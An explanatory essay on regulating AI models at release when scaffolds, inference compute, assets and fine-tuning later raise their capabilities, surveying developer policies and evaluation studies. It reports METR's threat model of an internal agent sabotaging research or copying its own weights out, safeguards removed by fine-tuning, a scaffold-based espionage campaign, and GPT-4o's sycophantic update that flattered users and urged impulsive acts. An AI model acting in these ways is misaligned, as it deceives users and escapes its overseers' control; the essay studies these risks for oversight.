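# Regulating AI models at release when their capabilities keep growing afterwards

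## How AI models came to be tested and approved at release

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, train a model, test it, and then release it by opening it to customers or publishing it for download. Much of the law and company policy on the most capable models centres on this release. Shortly before release, the developer, an outside tester or a public body examines the model for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Legal duties or company commitments then apply to the version that passed.

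People keep getting more out of a model after its release. They connect it to tools, write software around it, let it work longer on hard problems and train it further on their own data. Some of this lets the model succeed at tasks it failed in testing. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model itself has not changed, and the rules differ considerably in whether they require anyone to check for this.

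### One set of weights, three products

Here, a model is a trained neural network. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Developers keep issuing new versions of their models. A snapshot is one fixed version, as it was when tested or released.

A company might use one snapshot in three ways. In the first, a person types a question into a chat window and the model answers. The weights, the chat window, the company's standing instructions and the filter that blocks certain requests make up an AI system, which is a model plus the software, tools, instructions and limits through which people use it.

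For the second use, the company connects the same weights to a code editor and a command line. A program around the model, known as a scaffold, gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes, returns the error messages and prompts it for the next step, perhaps two hundred times. The result is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. In the third use, a larger scaffold starts twenty copies of the same weights. One copy divides up the job, most of the others work on the pieces, and a few check the results.

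The chatbot and the team use the same weights, but the chatbot can only suggest how to repair a large program, while the team may carry out the repair. The team also uses far more inference compute, the computing power spent on running a model rather than training it. Fine-tuning does change the weights, because it trains an existing model further, usually on far less data than the original training. A customer who fine-tunes the snapshot ends up with a slightly different model that the developer's tests never covered.

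### The steps of a release decision

The first company policies show the procedure in a simple form. The most important are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

Someone first has to decide whether a model needs full testing and approval. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a common criterion because a developer knows it before anyone has run a test. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested it as an initial filter in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

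Testers then check the model for dangerous capabilities. In one example that OpenAI sketched, a trial would compare how well biology undergraduates can write instructions for producing a dangerous agent with a search engine alone and with a search engine plus GPT. Testers also try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI planned to test versions that its staff had fine-tuned for a particular misuse, with no safeguards in place, to measure the worst case it knew of.

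The developer then compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI graded each kind of risk from "low" to "critical". A model reached "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if, for example, it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create such a threat. Next, the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI graded each model before and after adding them, and would deploy a model only if its grade after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

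In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model as two systems because it judged the model too capable in biology and cybersecurity for unrestricted sale. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in those fields. When a user asks it about certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic documented its tests in a system card, a public report that accompanies a release.

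Each later snapshot goes through the procedure again, though not always from the beginning. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based its assessment partly on the new model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). This saves work, but any error in the older assessment carries over to the newer one. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests again, and the results equalled or exceeded those of Mythos 5.

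### The premise

Take one dangerous ability, say finding and exploiting flaws in software, and suppose that a single number *C* can measure it. Then

*C* = *f*(*w*, *s*, *i*, *a*)

where *w* stands for the weights, *s* for the system around them (scaffold, tools, instructions), *i* for the inference compute spent on the task and *a* for special assets, things such as classified data or rare equipment that only some users possess.

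A test before release fixes all four variables. The testers take the snapshot *w*₀, build a scaffold *s*₀, allow a computing budget *i*₀, supply whatever assets *a*₀ they have, and obtain *C*₀ = *f*(*w*₀, *s*₀, *i*₀, *a*₀). Careful testers try many settings and keep the highest score, but they have only weeks to work and limited money. The rule is to release the model when *C*₀ + *m* < *T*, where *T* is the level the developer judges dangerous and *m* is a safety margin.

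Users then start to change the settings. Let *R*(*t*) be the set of all combinations (*w*, *s*, *i*, *a*) that somebody can actually reach by time *t* after the release. The premise of testing at release is that, for as long as the model remains in use,

the largest value of *f* over *R*(*t*) ≤ *C*₀ + *m*.

This is weaker than claiming that models don't change after release, because it allows gains that fit inside the margin. But *R*(*t*) tends to grow as people publish new techniques and computing gets cheaper. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access through an API (an interface for sending requests to the model) can shrink the set again by switching off fine-tuning or withdrawing the model. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

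A model's abilities improve at different rates, so each kind of danger needs its own inequality. In each one, *f* describes what the model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic defined its danger levels this way because it expected that a thief could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's trained refusals for less than one per cent of the cost of training. If the weights are secure and the safeguards hold, a release can stay safe even after the inequality fails.

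Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe a stronger form of the usual assumption, in which a model's capabilities depend primarily on the compute and data used in training. In the notation above, capabilities depend almost entirely on *w*. There was good evidence for this when the rules took shape. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular mathematical relations between training compute and performance, but they had no comparable way to predict what a clever scaffold would add. Goemans and colleagues argue that the assumption has since weakened, and they sort the gains that do not come from a better base model into those from inference compute, systems and assets.

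### Why release looked like the right moment

Very few companies could afford to train a leading model. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and noted that using a finished model was far cheaper. A regulator who acts before release therefore deals with a handful of firms instead of everybody who has an account. The main alternative at the time was rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids. Such rules can cover a hospital or a grid operator, but they do little about a criminal who uses the same model at home.

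Release was also the last point at which a mistake could be reversed. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta shared the model's weights with researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. A company can take a faulty model off its own servers, but it cannot recall files from strangers' computers, so any test that might reveal a reason not to publish the weights has to be done beforehand.

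Goemans and colleagues point out that improving a model through scaffolds and inference compute costs little compared with training a new one, and that a scaffold spreads freely once somebody publishes how to build it. The low price of using a model made the developer the convenient place to intervene, but it also lets thousands of outsiders try values of *s* and *i* that the developer never thought of.

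### The proposals of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023 with 24 listed authors, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards for the most capable models, reporting to government, and ways to enforce compliance. The strictest enforcement option was a licence to deploy, which they compared to the approval of medicines. A developer would have to show that it met the standards before putting a model into wide use. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest AI activities, and were possibly excessive for the models of that year.

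They also proposed how test results should guide release decisions. A model very unlikely to pose severe risks would need no extra restrictions. One with no discovered risks but notable uncertainty could be released under careful monitoring. One with some severe risks and some safe uses would need strong safeguards. If the developer could not reliably reduce a model's severe risks, it should not release the model.

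The same paper discusses at length how models can improve after release, through fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting, external tools, automatic searches for better prompts, and programs that build a model into larger software. It compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities also vary with the tools available. Even its lowest risk category covers only models that would remain safe "assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". The paper suggests repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and having the technical means to withdraw a model at short notice.

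They still relied on the premise, since they would let a model in the uncertain category move to "no severe risk" after a monitoring period of, for example, twelve months without clear evidence of danger. In effect they expected the worst of *R*(*t*) to appear within that period. Their own account of GPT-3 casts some doubt on this. Years after the model's first deployment, a user discovered a string of characters that made it malfunction. A malfunction is not a new ability, but the case shows that unexpected behavior in a widely used model can go undiscovered for years.

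The company policies came that autumn. ARC Evals, an AI testing organisation now called METR, had been advising developers on a common template. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that under such a policy, a company names the capabilities it could not handle safely, tests for them, and stops scaling up if its protections fall behind. A footnote extends "scaling" beyond larger training runs to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning. METR saw these voluntary policies as practice for later regulation and did not want them to replace it.

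Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model allowed for later gains in capability. A model belonged to the third of the company's safety levels if it already had certain capabilities, or if someone could bring them out with fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools or prompts for less than one per cent of the training cost. Anthropic promised to test models again every three months to catch such improvements. If a model on sale proved more capable than its tests had indicated, the company would stop supplying new customers and review existing uses.

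Anthropic's policy also set the margin *m*, requiring tests to give warning a factor of six in effective compute before the level of real concern. Effective compute is roughly the training compute a model would have needed without improvements in training technique. Anthropic said it chose six because it planned to test at every fourfold increase during training and wanted a buffer larger than that interval. It also expected this buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases where tests had underestimated a released model. A margin sized for growth between tests during training might not be wide enough for what users do after release, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet place a true upper bound on a model's capabilities. It has rewritten the policy several times since, most recently as version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

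OpenAI's December 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a much more effective way of prompting and calculate that cybersecurity risk will become "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. In response, the company halts work on the new model until it has adequate safeguards. The prompting technique would presumably also work on models that customers already use, but the scenario includes no measures for those models.

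In the United States, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. The order treated "AI model" and "AI system" as separate terms. It covered models that showed dangerous capabilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them, even if they had safeguards, but it did not define "easily". Companies had to report on an ongoing basis, and the Department of Energy was to build tests that could assess near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities. The reporting duty gave officials information but no power to refuse a release. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 order takes up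 some similar tasks on a voluntary basis but does not establish formal licensing.

### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raised a separate objection to testing models at release, which is that they can be dangerous before then. It argues that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense before sale because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. It compares AI models instead to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which are kept under strict security long before anyone puts them to use.

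METR described several ways in which an unreleased model could do harm. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse the model. An agent working inside the company could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms. Training is also harder to undo than deployment, because a company can switch off public access, but somebody can steal the weights once they exist.

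Anthropic had made part of this point in 2023, when it separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one and tied its security measures to the risks of possession. METR still said that testing before release was likely necessary. It also asked developers to forecast capabilities before training, secure the weights earlier, and test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff began using a model widely.

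## Capability gained from tools, scaffolds and inference compute

Even with the weights fixed at *w*₀, users can improve the system *s*, use more inference compute *i* or bring in new assets *a*. How much this undermines a test result depends on how much of it the testers had already tried. Estimates from 2023 suggested that cheap techniques could improve capabilities as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, or more. Newer measurements are mixed. Switching between good coding scaffolds usually makes little difference, but more inference compute makes a large difference in some fields, including hacking.

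### How a fixed model comes to do more

A language model reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The techniques below change what the model reads, how much it writes, or what other software does with its output.

On its own, a model cannot run a program or look up today's news. A developer can give it a tool by describing the tool in the model's input and specifying a format for requests. When the model writes a request in that format, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. Tools also provide feedback, so a model that can run its own code can read any error message and try again.

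Prompting changes only the text given to the model. A user can include a few solved examples, or ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought). Writing out reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it handles a long calculation better if it can write down intermediate results and read them back. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length without a special prompt, and users can often set how long the models reason. According to Goemans and colleagues, longer reasoning did little for earlier models, but reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) made models better at using it.

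Scaffolds vary a lot in complexity. METR, the testing organisation, uses two in most of its work. The simpler one, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result, and repeats. The other, Triframe, uses many copies of the model before each action. One copy suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The software then carries out the highest-rated action.

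A scaffold also has to manage memory. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once, and a long job fills it with old search results and test logs. Some scaffolds stop when the window is full, while others shorten the older material or have the model summarise it so the work can continue.

Another way to use more compute is to generate many answers and pick one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would then have about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct solution in fifty attempts. Somebody still has to recognise the correct solution, which is easy for code with good tests or for an attempted break-in, which either works or doesn't. Without such a check, the software can take the most common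 answer or have a second model grade the candidates, but both methods fail if the model keeps making the same mistake.

When several copies of a model work together as agents, each has its own context window, so the team can hold far more material than a single copy could. The copies can also work at the same time and check one another's work. But each copy uses tokens, so when a team outperforms a single agent, much of the advantage may come from the extra compute.

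### Inference gain, systems gain and asset gain

Goemans and colleagues call their three kinds of improvement non-model gains. *Inference gain* comes from spending more inference compute on one long attempt or many parallel ones. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model that beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

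*Systems gain* comes from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, though fine-tuning also changes the weights. Goemans and colleagues think most products built on a model add nothing dangerous, because standard tools and prompts are now widespread. They are concerned about a minority, such as Big Sleep, a Google system that connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. They also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025 and used it for espionage.

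*Asset gain* is the capability added by the special assets *a*. For example, a government could combine a model with classified knowledge of undisclosed software flaws or with unpublished data on enhanced pathogens. Few actors hold such assets, and those who do keep them secret, so outsiders can hardly measure what the combination would achieve.

In practice the categories overlap. A hacking agent needs a scaffold that helps it look for flaws and enough compute to try many attacks. In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for one coding benchmark. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models performed significantly better when retested. The earlier published scores had understated what those models could do, but nobody can tell from the upgrade how much of the difference was systems gain and how much inference gain.

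### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the gains from post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied after a model's initial training, on one scale. Test scores don't provide such a scale, because ten extra points on a mathematics test are not the same amount of progress as ten extra points on a general-knowledge test. They instead asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

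Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on a benchmark, and *p*\* with an enhancement. If training a model to reach *p*\* without the enhancement would take compute *C*′, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. Both training runs should use their compute as efficiently as possible, since otherwise the ratio would also reflect inefficient training.

Scores often rise by a roughly constant number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If that number is *k* and the enhancement adds *d* points, then

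compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*d*/*k*).

Suppose that a benchmark score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and that an enhancement adds 7 points. The enhancement then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. This result is very sensitive to *k*, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. If *k* were 5 instead of 10, the same 7-point improvement would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^1.4, or about 25.

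Davidson and colleagues relied on published papers rather than their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those benchmarks the enhancement was worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, despite having a translation tool.

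The table gives one example of each of the five types of enhancement, with the one-time cost of any fine-tuning and the later cost of running the model.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
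| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Choice of solution | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. So one could already argue in 2023 that a few people with little money could get an improvement that would have cost a developer millions in training.

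The individual estimates are much less reliable. The estimate for chain of thought relied on PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member had received too little training for its size, which made extra training compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with other models, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the method gave a meaningless answer. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting in mathematics, their formula returned 1.2 million, and they called some of their estimates in that analysis implausibly high.

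The published results are also subject to selection bias, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique performs best. The measure cannot be applied to many agents, since a language model without tools cannot browse the web or run an experiment, however much compute was used to train it. One also cannot multiply the gains from several enhancements together. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, but they lacked the data to check.

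Goemans and colleagues suggest that asset gain could be large, and cite this survey for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The survey's gains of that size come from cleaned scientific papers and human-written demonstrations and ratings. None of these are restricted assets, and using them involves changing the model's weights, so there is still no good estimate of asset gain.

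The survey suggests that enhancements often improved performance substantially in 2023, at least on the benchmarks where their inventors tried them. Some of that improvement is now standard, since current models already reason step by step and call tools at release. The gain that matters for a test at release is whatever enhancements can still add.

### Changing the scaffold

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reported that switching the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. Epoch AI concluded that the scaffold affected scores more than any other part of the benchmark's setup.

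These are the largest differences it found, and part of any such difference is luck, because a model given the same task twice may pass once and fail once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three widely used coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. To account for luck, they repeated many of the runs with nothing changed and checked whether a new scaffold made more difference than a second try.

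Liu and Han found that, on the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as running the same model again in the same scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold was best for all models, and the scaffolds' average scores across the seven models were within about 1.5 points of one another. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

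There were exceptions. With one small Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a long response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who happens to choose a bad pairing of model and scaffold can therefore underestimate the model substantially and be unable to tell from the score.

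METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found a similar result with longer tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about even. OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. METR suggested that the commercial products did no better partly because companies design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

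Some of the gap between this result and Epoch AI's figures, or the even larger differences reported in other studies, is probably noise. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Another part of the gap comes from how well the scaffold is connected to the test. In one study they discuss, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. So whether a model has a working scaffold matters much more than which of several good ones it has.

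The choice of scaffold can make a large difference when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a small open-weight Qwen model with a window of 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds per task. With the basic scaffold, the run ended when the window filled up. The improved scaffold began shortening old tool results once the window was half full, and prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the basic scaffold and 72 with the improved one. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the difference nearly disappeared. The improved scaffold therefore mostly made up for a shortage of memory. This is useful to people with modest hardware, but it does not show that the scaffold would raise the limit of what the model can do.

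All these studies concern coding, and two of them depend heavily on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems and solutions during training. A model that remembers the solution needs less help from its scaffold, so the benchmark could make scaffolds look less important than they are. Liu and Han found much the same pattern on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, but with only one model. They also had to cut off web access, because in 71% of early trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent had fetched the published fix from the internet, which is a gain from a tool but not the kind evaluators want to measure.

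On this evidence, a developer who tests with a competent scaffold has probably captured most of the gain that another general-purpose coding scaffold would provide. The studies provide little evidence about specialised systems such as Big Sleep, which are designed entirely around one kind of task.

### Raising the compute budget

The clearest evidence on inference compute comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models from three generations in one simple scaffold. They raised the token budget far above the usual levels, summarised earlier material when the context grew too long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

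The table shows what the extra tokens added beyond the highest budget that evaluators typically use for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
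| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on only twelve problems and varied widely. The two software benchmarks look less responsive to larger budgets than they are, because evaluators already give them generous budgets and the table counts only gains beyond those. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

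Part of the improvement came from letting models submit more than one answer, which added between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam) to the score from the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates the model's usefulness if its user cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. However, counting any correct submission is fairly realistic for an attacker trying to break into a computer, because the attacker can see whether an attempt has worked.

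Some of the largest effects AISI found were also in hacking. It had already reported with the security company Irregular, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. With the weights unchanged, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14.

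AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may well matter most for safety. One AISI test is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

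On AISI's set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving even at the large budget of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. For a rule that compares *C*₀ + *m* with a danger level, this is a more serious problem than the choice of scaffold, because anyone with enough money can raise the scores further by using more tokens than the testers did.

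AISI suggests that inference compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. This would explain why HealthBench scores did not improve with more compute. If this is right, tests of hacking ability will go out of date faster than tests of abilities that need slow laboratory work to confirm. That is only a guess for biological weapons, because HealthBench tests medical advice, which is a very different task from planning an experiment.

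### Is the base model still the bottleneck?

One could accept all of these measurements and still think regulators should concentrate on the model. On this view, scaffolds and compute elicit capabilities the model gained in training, and they add little to a weak model. The best-known demonstrations support this view. Goemans and colleagues concede that Big Sleep and other widely cited agents used models at or near the frontier.

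Liu and Han's results also support this. On their 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 36 and 38 in every scaffold, while the weaker of the two Qwen models never passed more than 15. They also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

More compute does not make up for a model's lack of ability. In AISI's simulated network attack, the oldest of the five models stopped improving early as compute increased, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off sooner than most of the newer ones. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues similarly noted that chain of thought helped large models more than small ones and that the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use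 tools.

The objection is largely right about the highest level that anyone can reach, but it does not follow that the results of a test at release will remain valid. If better models gain more from scaffolds and compute, then *f* rises more steeply in *s* and *i* as *w* improves, and each new generation leaves more room for gains after its release. AISI found this pattern in hacking. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the gap between it and older models widened.

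Goemans and colleagues reply instead that even if the ceiling stays at the frontier, cheap enhancements let more people reach a given level of capability below it. Suppose a harmful task requires capability *L*. Frontier models may have passed *L* long ago, but with safeguards and account checks restricting their use. If a better scaffold or a longer run lifts a freely available model to *L*, more people can do the task, even though the frontier has not advanced.

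There is decent evidence of such substitution. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, an agent built on GPT-3.5 beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a coding benchmark. A small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, beat a version trained with about 100 times as much compute because it generated a million candidate solutions per problem instead of a thousand. Goemans and colleagues describe a more recent case in which a new way of combining many attempts brought a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Lewis's experiment is another example, since the model was small, open-weight and compressed to run on limited memory.

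None of these studies measured how many more people gain access this way. Price is probably not the main barrier. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 US cents per attempt at the hard tasks, which take a skilled programmer at least an hour. Someone who only wants good code has little reason to get it from a weaker model. The substitution matters most to people whom a frontier developer would refuse to serve, because with an enhanced open-weight model they don't need to get around anyone's safeguards.

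Whether they can do serious harm with it depends on where *L* lies. The coding results suggest that a good scaffold can improve a small model by a useful amount while leaving it far behind the best. That would be enough for only some crimes. The answer also changes with time. AISI expects falling prices per token to bring very large token budgets within reach of more users, so a run of 50 million tokens that only a well-funded group would pay for at a model's release may later be an ordinary expense for the same weights and task.

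## Capability gained from further training after release

Unlike tools, scaffolds and larger token budgets, further training changes a model's weights, so earlier test results describe a different model. A developer can retrain a model it sells, a customer can do so through a fine-tuning service, and anybody can retrain an open-weight model. Who does the training largely determines who knows about it, who can repeat the tests and whether anyone can undo the change.

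### Who can see, test and undo a change

Developers often train a model further and keep selling it under the same name. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it over the next year. Such updates can make a model considerably more capable. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the open model OLMoE's average score rose from 35 to 48 after its makers redid the later stages of training and kept most of the original training unchanged.

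A developer that trains a model further after release knows what it changed, can rerun every test and can restore the old snapshot. It can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o by March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders depend on announcements to learn about updates, but companies disclose little about how often they make them, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

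With a fine-tuning service, the customer typically supplies the data, and the provider trains the model and runs it on its own machines. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes one such product, Amazon's Nova Forge, which lets companies build private variants of a model. Provider and customer can both test a variant, but the customer mostly wants to know whether it does its job, and the provider would have to check every customer's variant for dangers. Outside testers may never learn that a variant exists, though the provider can still switch it off.

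Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stress that a developer cannot observe what people do with a model after they download its weights. Anyone can test the published original, but outsiders cannot examine a retrained copy unless its owner shares it. A skilled team can also publish an altered version for people who could not have made it themselves. Z.AI therefore released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It gave vetted security partners access first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

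Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that this also applies to hosted models that customers can fine-tune. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that tests of a model's visible responses before an update cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned afterwards.

### When behaviour changes and ability does not

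Further training can change what a model can do, what it tends to do, or both. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, calls the first capabilities and the second propensities. Propensities include how readily a model refuses, how honest it is and how it talks to people. In one case the paper cites, a developer rewarded a model for a "nerdy" conversational style, and the model started mentioning goblins more often, though it could presumably talk about them before.

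The formula *C* = *f*(*w*, *s*, *i*, *a*) covers only capability. An update could leave all of a model's biology and hacking scores unchanged and still make it treat users badly. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because of how the model behaved.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the model's reinforcement learning. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

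OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including tests of behaviour, had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other signals were positive.

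After watching how people used GPT‑4o for two days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model's sycophantic behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act.

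OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not actively announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

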